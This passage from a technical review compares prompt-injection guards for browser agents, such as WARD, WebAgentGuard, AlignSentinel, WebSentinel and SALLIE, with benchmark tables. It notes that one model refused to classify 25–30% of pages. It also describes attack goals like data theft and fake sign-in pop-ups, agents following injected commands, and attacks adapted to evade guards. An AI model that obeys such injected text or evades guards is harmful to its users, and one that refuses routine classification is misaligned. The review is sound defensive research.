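| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58.7 → 73.1% | 69.5 → 56.0% | 48.2 → 70.1% | 19.8 → 33.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.2 → 88.2% | 60.8 → 56.1% | 54.1 → 74.4% | 27.5 → 35.1% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 29.9 → 91.2% | 65.5 → 64.3% | 40.3 → 60.6% | 18.6 → 24.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 52.9 → 27.0% | 22.9 → 24.6% | 63.4 → 76.0% | 60.1 → 63.8% |
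| Gemma-4-31B | 89.8 → 99.3% | 46.3 → 79.9% | 42.1 → 40.0% | 31.0 → 11.1% |

CmdCompare helps most on the request side when a model quotes the right text but compares it badly. Llama-4-Scout, the clearest case, rises from 29.9% to 91.2%. Gemma-3-27B gets worse because its quotations are often wrong, so even a careful comparison uses the wrong words.

The results on images are less encouraging. For four models, CmdCompare catches many more attacks but also raises more false alarms on the twins, much as a lower threshold would. The comparison is strict, so a model may classify "Continue to checkout" as a deviation from "buy these glasses", even though it is a step towards buying them. Part of the fall in CFC_I comes from better recall, since the newly caught attacks join the set S and are probably the ones the models read least well.

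Gemma-4-31B is the exception, with far fewer false alarms and nearly the same recall. But in about a third of the cases where it stopped flagging a twin, the first step had quoted nothing, so the comparison did not contribute. GPT-5.6-luna does slightly worse on all four measures, which suggests a developer with a strong model should leave CmdCompare out.

Lee and Choi acknowledge several limits. The injections are drawn on screenshots and don't exist in the pages' HTML. Models carried out nearly every step of the construction, with little human checking of the labels. The CFC_T test relies on the model's own quotation and never shows the model the page again. The comparison includes no purpose-built guards, so it cannot show whether training would fix these failures.

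### Stronger models on other tests

Larger commercial models did better in a May 2026 comparison by Cao and colleagues, who were evaluating WARD, their own trained guard. The team prompted each model to act as a guard and ran it once. Their own test set, WARD-Test, contains unfamiliar sites and platforms. Half the pages in WARD-Test and PopUp are harmless, so the false positive rates below follow from the published accuracy and recall.

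| Prompted model | WARD-Test recall | WARD-Test FPR | PopUp recall | PopUp FPR | VPI-Bench recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.1% | 5.1% | 99.6% | 1.8% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.4% | 16.5% | 99.7% | 0.4% | 95.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.2% | 6.8% | 99.5% | 17.4% | 87.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 16.5% of the harmless pages in one set and 0.4% in the other, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the reverse pattern, so a developer can't assume that a false positive rate measured on one collection of pages will hold on another. Larger commercial models weren't necessarily more accurate. GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash were both slightly more accurate on WARD-Test than the larger models in their families. Very small models needed more than a prompt. Qwen-3.5-0.8B flagged 37% of the harmless pages, while WARD, which is trained from the same model, makes very few mistakes.

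These recall figures are well above GPT-5.6-luna's 73.4% on Mind2Web-Injection. One likely reason is that many of WARD's attacks have goals that look suspicious whatever the user asked for, such as extracting the user's information, whereas Lee and Choi's texts are meant to be innocuous on their own. But the two tests used different models, so the size of this effect is unknown.

A prompted guard can be useful without perfect recall. Cao and colleagues report that a guard running on GPT-4o more than halved the rate of completed attacks on VPI-Bench, to 13.6% for the Claude agent and 23.9% for the Gemini agent.

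*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reports the newest scores. Most of its 38,675 attack pages carry injections that a deployed browser agent encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. Each attack page has a harmless copy with the injection removed, so a model can't do well by learning which topics or layouts go with attacks. However, the test has no aligned twins and doesn't show whether a model can recognise a command that suits the request.

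The recall figures below again follow from the published accuracy and false positive rates.

| Prompted model | Input | Recall | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | HTML | 96.5% | 14.3% | 91.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | HTML | 97.6% | 21.0% | 89.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | HTML | 98.9% | 25.3% | 88.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | HTML | 80.1% | 4.0% | 86.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Screenshot | 83.2% | 28.1% | 78.7% |
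| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Screenshot | 64.3% | 33.8% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Screenshot | 25.0% | 6.7% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Screenshot | 23.5% | 12.5% | 34.5% |

Even the strongest models differ in how readily they flag pages. GPT-6 Astra has the best F1 but flags one harmless page in seven, while Claude Opus 5.5 flags one in 25 and misses a fifth of the attacks. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer for 25% to 30% of the pages, depending on the format. It flagged 6.5% of the harmless HTML pages it did answer for, or 23.6% of all harmless HTML pages if refusals count as flags. The screenshot test included none of the largest models, and the four it did include were much weaker.

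The recall figures are probably too high. Chen and colleagues took six votes from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on whether each live page contained a real injection, and kept pages with at least four votes in favour. This left out attacks that such models tend to overlook. The prompt may also matter a great deal. Claude Sonnet 5 checked the finished pages, and a harmless copy had to be judged benign in every format. If Sonnet 5 also made that judgement, as the description suggests, then under a different prompt it later flagged a quarter of the pages it had passed.

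BrowseSafe++ also gives a reason to ask the question in a separate call, even with the same model. Fifteen models carried out the user's task on the attacked pages and, in a separate test, classified the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged the page when classifying it. Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages. These figures use a broad definition of "followed", with another model classifying the responses. Under a stricter check of whether the attacker's goal was met, the original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 on only about 2% of tasks.

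### Does the request itself help?

None of these tests removes the user's request to measure its effect. The closest evidence is for text. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) gave two small general models the user's request and the output of a tool, such as a calendar lookup, and asked whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. With thresholds set so that 1% of harmless outputs triggered an alarm, Qwen2.5-7B caught 57% and 54% of the injections on two agent benchmarks, and Llama 3.1 8B caught 55% and 78%. The best trained text detector caught 82% and 100%.

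Liu used a single prompt, which included the request, so there are no results without it. He did test Sheltron both ways. Sheltron is a small classifier that can accept the request, though its documentation doesn't describe this use. Adding the request lowered its recall at the same 1% rate from 20% to 9% on one benchmark and from 95% to 65% on the other. The request can evidently worsen the performance of a model that hasn't learned to use it.

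The question in the prompt also limits what a guard can find, and Liu's question is about actions. On another benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B caught 69% of one kind of attack involving code and 61% of another, but only 1% of the injections that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question, for example by making it reply in an unreadable encoding. Liu suggests that a broader question might cover these injections, but with more false alarms.

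### AlignSentinel: three kinds of text

A guard with two labels has to put helpful instructions and plain information in the same category. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AlignSentinel*, give them separate labels. Each input x is judged against a higher-priority instruction s, which for a tool's output is the user's request:

- a misaligned instruction attempts to override the task that s sets;
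- an aligned instruction is consistent with that task;
- a non-instruction input neither reinforces nor contradicts s.

Their example of an aligned instruction is a grammar tool's advice to a writing assistant to use the active voice. A detector that looks only for instructions would flag that advice.

AlignSentinel doesn't ask a model for a verdict. It trains a small classifier on the model's attention weights, numbers that determine how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. A model with L layers and H attention heads per layer produces L × H such weights for every pair of tokens. For token i in the tool's output and token j in the request, AlignSentinel collects them in a vector zᵢⱼ. One version averages the vectors over all pairs and classifies the result:

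z̄ = (1 / (|x| · |s|)) Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ,

where |x| and |s| are the numbers of tokens. The other version passes each vector through a small network before averaging, which preserves local patterns that a plain average would blur. This second version usually works better. Misaligned text tends to pay less attention to the request, and the classifier learns the pattern across all layers and heads.

The better version, running on Qwen3-8B, missed at most 2% of injections and flagged at most 1% of harmless outputs when tested on tool outputs from agents it hadn't seen in training. DataSentinel's false positive rate on the same data ranged from zero to 48%, depending on the subject area. The third label helps only a little, lowering the averaging version's false positive rates from up to 4% to 1% or less. On an outside benchmark, the better version missed at most 5% of attacks, with false positive rates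 between zero and 6% on three models.

It is less certain that the classifier has learned how tool outputs relate to the user's request. GPT-4o wrote the test data, and the misaligned outputs often ask for things that look wrong in almost any context, such as a scam or other people's private shopping data, while the aligned ones offer mild advice, such as applying a coupon at checkout. A classifier could separate these while largely ignoring the request. A set of twins like Lee and Choi's, pairing the same tool output with different requests, would test this.

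AlignSentinel also needs access to the model's internals and handles only text, and Jia and colleagues leave agents that read images to future work. They tested an attacker who used an automated search to rewrite injections until the classifier became less confident. The share of injections it missed rose from zero to between 5% and 8%. The rewritten injections also worked less often on the model, but the search ran for only 50 steps per example.

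### WebSentinel: checking each segment against the page

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WebSentinel*, instead ask whether a piece of the page belongs on that page. The first of their guard's two steps extracts the parts of the HTML where an injection is likely to appear, such as forms, comments, emails, messages and pop-ups. Simple code patterns find most of these, but pop-ups vary too much, so GPT-4o looks for them. On harmless pages, patterns alone found 1% of the pop-ups, GPT-4o with a basic prompt found 65%, and GPT-4o with a detailed prompt and examples found all of them.

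In the second step, GPT-4o examines one segment at a time alongside a shortened copy of the page. It identifies the page's purpose and what the segment does, then checks whether the segment duplicates an existing element, repeats a function the page already has, pressures or misleads the reader, or deceptively requests sensitive data. A final check protects ordinary items such as payment forms and cookie notices from being flagged. If any segment fails, WebSentinel flags the page and can identify the segment responsible.

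Wang and colleagues tested it on five families of attack, including EIA, PopUp, WASP and VPI-Bench. It missed at most 1.2% of the attacks in any family and flagged at most 1.4% of any group of harmless pages. They also removed its parts one at a time to find which ones its performance depends on.

| Version | EIA attacks missed | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Complete WebSentinel | 1.2% | 1.3% |
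| No list of checks, only a yes-or-no question | 30.3% | 19.7% |
| Segment without the surrounding page | 49.7% | 54.8% |
| Whole page without extracting segments | 62.3% | 39.5% |

All four versions use GPT-4o, so the large differences between them suggest that dividing the page and asking specific questions can matter as much as the choice of model. Shortening the page cut the text by a factor of 11 and the running time by a factor of six, with no loss of accuracy.

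Wang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the screenshots and asked whether each page was contaminated. It caught 94% of the VPI-Bench attacks but only 15% of the EIA attacks, a far lower rate than in WAInjectBench. Results for one attack family can therefore vary greatly with the version of the attack tested.

WebSentinel's scores are near-perfect partly because its segment types match the places where these five attack families put their content, and it examines nothing outside the segments it extracts. The test measures how well it recognises known kinds of attack, and an unfamiliar kind could succeed more often. Like other guards that read only HTML, it also misses words inside image files.

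WebSentinel doesn't receive the user's request. It would probably allow a "continue to checkout" banner on a shop page even if the user only wanted a price, because the banner fits the page's purpose. But it could flag a second payment form that doesn't belong on the page, even when the user wants to pay and the form's wording fits the request.

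## Guards trained on screenshots, page text and the user's request

A developer can build a guard by further training a small model on thousands of pages labeled as attacked or harmless, instead of giving a general model its instructions in a single prompt. WebAgentGuard and WARD were both built this way. WebAgentGuard has versions with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and WARD has versions with 0.8 billion and 2 billion. All four are based on open-weight Qwen models. They take the user's request, the screenshot and the page text, then write out some reasoning followed by a verdict.

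### WebAgentGuard

Attacked pages are hard to collect in bulk from the live web, so Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 write the pages. For each page, they gave it one of 164 topics, such as insurance or winter sports, and one of 230 visual styles, which range from a law firm's site to a pirate's treasure map. They made 20 pages per topic, took a screenshot of each, and had GPT-5 write a user's request to go with it.

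To make the attacked versions, they inserted an instruction at a random place in the HTML and took a new screenshot. The instructions come from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday tasks that Stanford researchers compiled to train language models to follow instructions. Most of these tasks are harmless in themselves and stand out only because they are unrelated to the page or the request. The unattacked pages contain no inserted text, so a guard could do well on this data just by noticing text that looks out of place.

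Training had two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce model answers. GPT-5 wrote these answers. It received the correct label for each page, along with an instruction to reason as if it didn't know the label. Chen and colleagues threw out answers that gave the label away early or reached the wrong verdict, which left 1,921 examples. The model then learned to minimise

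−Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | Iᵢ, Sᵢ, Hᵢ),

where yᵢ is GPT-5's reasoning and verdict for example i, and I, S and H are the request, screenshot and page text.

The second stage was reinforcement learning on another 3,454 pages. The model writes five answers for each page, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. An answer earns 1 only if it follows the required format and its verdict is correct. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each answer with the rest of its group by computing an advantage:

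Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₅)) / std(r₁, …, r₅),

where rᵢ is the reward of answer i and std is the standard deviation.

Suppose a page contains an injection and the model produces five answers. Three report the injection in the right format, one labels the page clean, and one has the right verdict in the wrong format. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49. The three good answers each get an advantage of (1 − 0.6) / 0.49 = 0.82, and the other two each get −1.22. On a harder page where only one answer succeeds, that answer gets 2.0 and the others get −0.5, so a rare success has more influence than a common one. If all five answers succeed or all five fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

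GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, by maximising the average over pages of

(1/5) Σᵢ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β · KL.

Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the updated model divided by its probability before the update. The clip function keeps this ratio within limits. If ε were 0.2, a good answer would bring no further gain once it had become 20% more likely. KL measures how far the model has drifted from its state after fine-tuning, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

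The reward does not depend on whether the reasoning makes sense. Chen and colleagues describe two attacks that the 8B version missed. In both, the guard identified the injected instructions in its reasoning, then justified a verdict of clean. In one of them, the user wanted affordable glasses and the page offered a script for finding low prices. The guard reasoned that the script would help with the user's request.

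### WARD

Cao and colleagues trained WARD on 177,585 examples, about 33 times as many as were used for WebAgentGuard. For the first of two sources of examples, an agent carried out harmless tasks on 709 popular real websites, and the team saved the screenshot and HTML at every step. They then added text to the saved pages in formats such as pop-ups, banners, footers and chat boxes.

The second source is a set of 10 simulated platforms for email, messaging, shopping, social media and shared projects. The added text appears where a user could have written it, such as in a message, a comment or a product description. A real attacker could write there without controlling the site.

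Gemini 3 Flash wrote the attack text for each page, given the page, the user's request and a malicious goal. The goals fall into six types:

- extracting the user's information
- taking unauthorised actions
- producing content that breaks a policy
- manipulating a single step in the interface
- altering the agent's memory
- making the agent do the user's task badly

Some attacks are in the HTML only, some in the screenshot only and some in both, whereas WebAgentGuard's training attacks are always in both.

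Cao and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash write harmless text for the same kinds of places, so the guard has to read a banner in the training data to tell whether it is an attack or an ordinary notice. The data contains 90,802 harmless examples and 86,783 attacks. This control is weaker than the aligned twins that Lee and Choi use, because the harmless text only has to suit the page and need not be worded as a command.

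WARD's reasoning examples also differ from WebAgentGuard's. Gemini 3 Flash had to work out the label and the location of the attack from the page, and received a hint only after a wrong answer. This should produce reasoning that depends more on the page and less on knowing the answer in advance. WARD outputs its reasoning, the attacker's goal, the location of the attack and the label. After this initial training, Cao and colleagues trained WARD on attacks aimed at the guard itself and on attacks that adapt to it.

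WARD receives the page's text and HTML tag names, but not the tags' attributes, so like WebAgentGuard, it doesn't receive the links' destinations.

### Detection scores

Cao and colleagues ran both guards and four guards for harmful content on five test sets. The figures in the next table are percentages, and a dash means the guard raised no alarms, so its precision is undefined.

| Guard | WARD-Test recall / precision | PopUp recall / precision | EIA recall | VPI-Bench recall | WASP recall |
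|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARD-0.8B | 99.6 / 99.1 | 100 / 99.96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| WARD-2B | 99.7 / 98.8 | 100 / 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| WebAgentGuard-4B | 78.4 / 97.8 | 37.6 / 91.1 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 50.0 |
| WebAgentGuard-8B | 85.2 / 98.5 | 76.1 / 96.4 | 84.7 | 78.1 | 58.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 23.2 / 97.2 | 0.3 / 58.3 | 25.0 | 54.6 | 45.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 40.7 / 100 | 0 / – | 6.7 | 0 | 0 |
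| Llama Guard 3 Vision (11B) | 0 / – | 0 / – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL (7B) | 0 / – | 0 / – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On WARD-Test, the smaller version of WARD missed 6 of 1,500 attacks and flagged 14 of 1,500 harmless pages. On PopUp, it caught all 2,682 attacks and flagged one harmless page. Its base model, given only a prompt, caught 74% of the attacks in each set.

WebAgentGuard-4B caught 95.5% of the EIA attacks, which exist only in the HTML, but 37.6% of the PopUp attacks, which exist only in the screenshot. This may be because every injected instruction in its training data was present in the page text, so the model could learn to find attacks there and make little use of the screenshot. The 8B version has a smaller gap between the two rates but is worse on EIA and VPI-Bench, so size alone doesn't determine the result.

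Training a guard on injections also doesn't help it catch attacks that don't appear in its input. BrowseSafe, an earlier guard that reads only HTML, caught 94.8% of the EIA attacks but none of the PopUp or VPI-Bench attacks.

### Why guards for harmful content miss injections

Llama Guard 4 evaluates the prompt text and the image together, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. It has 15 times as many parameters as WARD, but it caught only 7 of the 2,682 PopUp attacks and raised 5 false alarms.

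The difference comes from the labels the models learned. Llama Guard 4 sorts content into hazard categories. NVIDIA, which distributes the model, says these are based on the safety taxonomy of the industry group MLCommons, with an added category for abuse of code tools. A pop-up that tells an agent to click a button fits none of these categories, because clicking a button isn't dangerous or illegal.

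Llama Guard 4's better result on VPI-Bench fits this explanation. As Zhang and colleagues point out, VPI-Bench's pages state the malicious task openly, and a request to steal or destroy someone's files can look harmful whoever makes it.

The other large guard in the table, gpt-oss-safeguard, labels content under a policy that the developer writes instead of a fixed list of hazards, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025). A different policy might have produced different scores. But the guard accepts only text, so no policy would let it find the PopUp attacks.

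### Results with the guards attached to agents

Both teams also ran their guards alongside agents on VPI-Bench. Chen and colleagues reported that at most 1.8% of attacks succeeded on the replicas of Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News. Cao and colleagues later added the messaging and email platforms. The table gives the percentage of attacks that the agent completed.

| Guard | Claude agent: three websites | Claude agent: messages | Claude agent: email | Gemini agent: three websites | Gemini agent: messages | Gemini agent: email |
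|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 to 36.7 | 46.2 | 37.2 | 84.2 to 96.5 | 73.3 | 46.7 |
| WebAgentGuard-4B | 0 to 0.6 | 10.0 | 8.3 | 0 to 1.8 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| WebAgentGuard-8B | 0 to 1.7 | 13.3 | 11.7 | 0 | 7.7 | 8.9 |
| WARD, both versions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

WebAgentGuard is still a large improvement on no guard, but nearly all the attacks that got past it were in messages and emails. Its training pages are generic websites with injected instructions in random places. In an inbox, the attacker's instruction is one message among others, many of which also ask the reader to do something.

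WARD flagged all 306 VPI-Bench cases in the detection test, and an attack can't succeed if the guard stops the agent on every attacked page. The attack success rates of zero in the agent test therefore confirm that the guard works when connected to an agent, but they aren't a separate measurement of how well it detects attacks.

### What the data and the training stages contributed

Chen and colleagues trained versions of WebAgentGuard with one stage or the other left out. They measured accuracy on their own test set of 500 attacked and 500 harmless pages.

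| Training | 4B: accuracy | 4B: VPI-Bench recall | 8B: accuracy | 8B: VPI-Bench recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 40.5% | 53.2% | 42.2% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 91.0% | 73.5% | 53.2% | 42.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | 99.2% | 85.0% | 99.2% | 84.3% |
| Both | 98.2% | 86.0% | 99.2% | 87.6% |

Fine-tuning on fewer than 2,000 examples produced nearly all of the improvement. With reinforcement learning added, the 4B version caught 3 more of the 306 VPI-Bench attacks and the 8B version caught 10 more. Accuracy on the team's own test fell by a point for one version and stayed the same for the other.

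Reinforcement learning alone did not improve the 8B model. The untrained model didn't reliably follow the required format, so its answers earned no reward. When all five answers to a page score zero, their advantages are also zero, as in the worked example above, and the model has nothing to learn from. Fine-tuning first solves this by teaching the model the format.

For WARD, Cao and colleagues varied the source of the training pages. The table gives recall for the 0.8B version.

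| Training data | WARD-Test | PopUp | EIA | VPI-Bench | WASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated platforms only | 95.3% | 81.2% | 87.8% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Real websites only | 86.4% | 100% | 100% | 76.5% | 100% |
| Both | 98.8% | 99.7% | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Both, plus training on attacks against the guard | 99.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Training on real websites with added pop-ups and banners prepares the guard for PopUp but not for VPI-Bench, which includes messages and emails, while training on simulated platforms prepares it for VPI-Bench but not for PopUp. The last two rounds of training barely change scores on either benchmark and are mainly meant to protect the guard against attackers who target it.

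These results suggest that a trained guard's performance depends heavily on whether its training data covered the kind of place where an attack appears. WARD-0.8B beats a WebAgentGuard model ten times its size, most likely because its training data is broader, although the two are also built on different generations of Qwen.

Cao and colleagues report only recall for the partly trained versions, and they didn't train a version without the harmless inserted text. This text plausibly keeps false alarms down, but the published results don't isolate its effect.

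Neither team tested its guard without the user's request, either. Both guards receive the request but may make little use of it. An Alpaca instruction is out of place on a shop page whatever the user wants, and a demand for the user's private data is suspicious under any request. Only WARD's sixth type of goal, making the agent do its task badly, is defined by the task. Testing the guards on Lee and Choi's pairs would show how much of the context they use.

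One of WARD's published failures involves that sixth type. A user wanted a list of second-hand bicycles under a certain price, and the attacker added a box to the page with ten invented listings. The guard classified the page as harmless. Cao and colleagues say the box looked like the summaries on real sites, and a stricter guard would flag more of those too. They also note that WARD may not detect pixel attacks such as WebInject.

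### How much weight the scores can bear

Almost all of these numbers come from one connected group of researchers. Eight of WebAgentGuard's ten authors also worked on WARD, and Tri Cao is the first author of both *WARD* and *VPI-Bench*. The people who built the guards also chose the baselines, prepared the inputs and in some cases made the tests, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

WARD-Test is the closest to WARD's training data. Its websites and platforms are new to the guard, but its attacks come from the same process and apparently the same model. Different writers produced the attacks in the other four sets, so those sets are better evidence. Even there, the attacks are mostly in places that WARD's training covered, such as pop-ups, messages, emails and posts. WASP also has only 84 cases, and a perfect score on that many is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 4%.

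Some guards also have very different scores in the two papers.

| Guard and test | Recall in *WebAgentGuard* | Recall in *WARD* |
|---|---|---|
| WebAgentGuard-4B, PopUp | 70.6% | 37.6% |
| WebAgentGuard-8B, PopUp | 90.2% | 76.1% |
| WebAgentGuard-4B, VPI-Bench | 86.0% | 89.5% |
| WebAgentGuard-8B, VPI-Bench | 87.6% | 78.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, VPI-Bench | 69.0% | 0% |
| GuardReasoner-VL, EIA | 58.9% | 0% |
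| Prompt Guard 2, EIA | 92.8% | 0.9% |

The PopUp results may differ because each team generated its own pages from the published attack. That can't explain the differences on VPI-Bench, which supplies ready-made attacks. Chen and colleagues left the random sampling of words at its default setting, while Cao and colleagues turned it off. This could shift a score by a few points but probably couldn't turn 69% into zero. The gap seems more likely to come from differences in the prompt, in how the teams prepared the page text, or in how they converted the guards' output into verdicts.

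The two papers differ on how often harmful-content guards raise an alarm on EIA and VPI-Bench, but both support the conclusion that these guards can't separate attacked pages from harmless ones. Recall on a set made up only of attacks is not enough to judge a guard, because it doesn't measure false alarms. On Chen and colleagues' own test set, which is half harmless, Llama Guard 3 Vision caught 1.4% of the attacks, and on their PopUp pages it caught 4%. More than half of its alarms were false in both cases. GuardReasoner-VL caught 0.2% and 1.3%, respectively.

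Rankings from one test may not hold on another. Liu compared 15 text detectors on several benchmarks and measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. τ was 0.01 between a set of emails and tables and a set of agents' tool outputs. It was 0.28 between two sets of agents' tool outputs, so a pair of detectors came out in the same order about 64% of the time. Liu tested neither WARD nor WebAgentGuard, but there is no obvious reason why rankings would be more consistent for guards that also read images.

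### A guard trained on captured attacks

In *BrowseSafe++*, a separate team at Perplexity and Purdue University, with a different Chen as first author, trained two detectors called BrowseSafe-Guard. Their results give some idea of what to expect on attacks from the live web. Both start from the same 0.8B model as the smaller WARD. One reads a page's text and the other reads its screenshot, and neither receives the user's request.

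They trained on 29,500 of the benchmark's pairs of attacked and clean pages. The detector gives each page a score f, and training minimises

½[BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻)),

where x⁺ is the attacked page and x⁻ its clean copy. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is the usual penalty for a wrong or unconfident label. The last term, with softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), adds a penalty when the attacked page doesn't score higher than its copy by at least the margin m, and λ sets its weight. With a margin of 1, two equal scores give a penalty of 1.31. If the attacked page scores 2 points higher, the penalty falls to 0.31. Nothing that the two pages share can widen the gap between their scores, so the detector has to find the injection.

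On test pages from the same collection, the text detector caught about 98% of the attacks in HTML and flagged 1.4% of the harmless pages. The screenshot detector caught about 93% and flagged 6.1%. Its F1 was 93.3%, far better than the 78.7% that the best prompted model reached on the same screenshots. The screenshot detector still scored well below WARD.

Nobody has run WARD on these pages, so part of the gap may come from WARD receiving the text and the picture together. Still, a model of the same size made many more mistakes on a test made up mostly of attacks that people had put on real websites, which is a reason to doubt that WARD's recall would be near-perfect in daily use.

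### An outside test of WARD

Cao and colleagues have published WARD-2B's weights, so other researchers can run it. Zhang and colleagues tested both versions in November 2026. They didn't test WebAgentGuard, and there seems to be no comparable outside test of it.

Their results on VPI-Bench's pop-ups support the original claims. Without a guard, their web agent started the attacker's task in 98.8% of runs, and their computer-use agent completed the attack on 82.7% of the pages that offered a malicious download. With either version of WARD, both figures fell to zero. WARD also raised no alarms in 60 harmless runs with each agent.

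By contrast, the WARD guards barely helped on Zhang and colleagues' own pages, which contained ordinary-looking notices, even though the attacker had not adapted them to any guard. The web agent carried out the harmful act in 88.7% of runs with WARD-0.8B and 87.0% with WARD-2B, compared with 89.3% with no guard. For the computer-use agent, WARD-0.8B made no difference and WARD-2B lowered the rate by half a percentage point, to 91.5%.

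WARD was poorly equipped to catch these attacks. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the malicious goal into the text of WARD's training examples, but these notices contain no sign of it. The link's address would have been the best clue, but WARD removes it when preparing the HTML. A careful person who saw only the screenshot might well make the same mistake.

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned WARD-2B on their attack pages to see whether more training would fix the problem.

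| | Original WARD-2B | Retrained WARD-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful act completed, web agent | 87.0% | 0% |
| Harmful act completed, computer-use agent | 91.5% | 0% |
| False alarms on harmless versions of the pop-ups, web agent | 1.1% | 76.7% |
| False alarms on harmless versions of the pop-ups, computer-use agent | 1.1% | 38.9% |
| False alarms on harmless VPI-Bench pop-ups, web agent | 0% | 42.1% |
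| False alarms on harmless VPI-Bench pop-ups, computer-use agent | 0% | 45.6% |

The retrained guard stopped every attack, but it had largely learned to treat pop-ups as attacks. Adding harmless pop-ups to the new training data, as Cao and colleagues did originally, would probably reduce the false alarms. The guard still couldn't always tell a real sign-in notice from a fake one, because the two can have exactly the same words and appearance. Even a guard given the link's address would need a way to recognise legitimate outside addresses, since many sites send users to another company's page to sign in.

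## Detecting injections from the model's own activations and answers

A guard can use a VLM's activations to detect attacks without needing a model to write a verdict. Activations are the vectors the VLM computes for each token at each layer as it processes an input, and they may already differ between attacked and harmless inputs. AlignSentinel uses attention weights in a similar way, but only for text.

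Each token enters a language model as a vector. Every layer adds to that vector, partly by using information from earlier tokens, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Detectors often use the last token's vector because only the last token can draw on the whole input, including the image. A single run of the input through the layers, called a forward pass, produces this vector at every layer before the model writes anything.

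### How SALLIE works

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) compares these vectors with stored vectors from labeled examples and leaves the VLM unchanged. For a new input, SALLIE runs one forward pass and takes the last token's vector at each layer. It can then shorten the vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the stored examples vary most.

At each layer l, SALLIE finds the k stored examples whose vectors point in the most similar directions. The layer's score is the share of these neighbours that are malicious:

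p⁽ˡ⁾(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ∈N 1[yᵢ = malicious],

where N is the set of k nearest neighbours and yᵢ is the label of example i. SALLIE averages the scores over a range of layers L and raises an alarm if the average reaches the threshold τ:

p̄(x) = (1/|L|) Σₗ∈L p⁽ˡ⁾(x) ≥ τ.

Suppose k is 5 and the range has three layers. If 4, 5 and 3 of the neighbours in those layers are malicious, the layers score 0.8, 1.0 and 0.6, which average 0.8. SALLIE flags the input if τ is 0.7 but allows it if τ is 0.9.

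The stored examples are about 44,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious inputs, with text and images pooled. Jailbreaks and prompt injections share the "malicious" label, so an alarm doesn't show whether the user or an outsider is responsible. The model also processes any text that accompanies an image, so the user's request could affect the score, but Azov and colleagues don't test whether it does.

### Calibrating the detector

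A developer has to choose k, the number of PCA dimensions, the range of layers and the threshold. Azov and colleagues compared three ways of doing this on small open models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters:

- Shared settings are the same for every model.
- Threshold-only calibration keeps the shared settings but gives each model its own threshold.
- Full calibration chooses everything separately for each model.

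They made these choices on a validation set kept separate from the stored examples and the final test. They aimed to miss as few attacks as possible while flagging at most 0.1% of the harmless validation inputs. The final test has 2,619 inputs, including 646 attack images and 460 harmless ones. The table gives the results for images.

| Model | F1, shared settings | F1, own threshold | Recall / FPR, own threshold | F1, full calibration | Recall / FPR, full calibration |
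|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 97.5% / 0% | 0.96 | 100% / 10.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 96.4% / 0.7% | – | – |
| Gemma 3 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 54.5% / 0% | 0.83 | 70.7% / 0% |
| SmolVLM2 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 22.8% / 0.2% | 0.44 | 28.2% / 0% |

Phi-3.5 improved from 0.50 to 0.99 just by lowering its threshold from 0.90 to 0.68. The shared threshold was 0.90 because it also had to keep false alarms low on Gemma 3. Phi-3.5 had no false alarms on 460 images, but its true false-alarm rate on similar images could still be as high as 0.8%.

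Gemma 4 is a better test of whether the settings transfer, because Azov and colleagues didn't use it to choose k, the PCA dimensions or the layers. Resetting its threshold raised F1 from 0.68 to 0.98 on images and from 0.62 to 0.79 on text. SmolVLM2 did poorly on images under all three approaches, so the method doesn't work equally well with every model.

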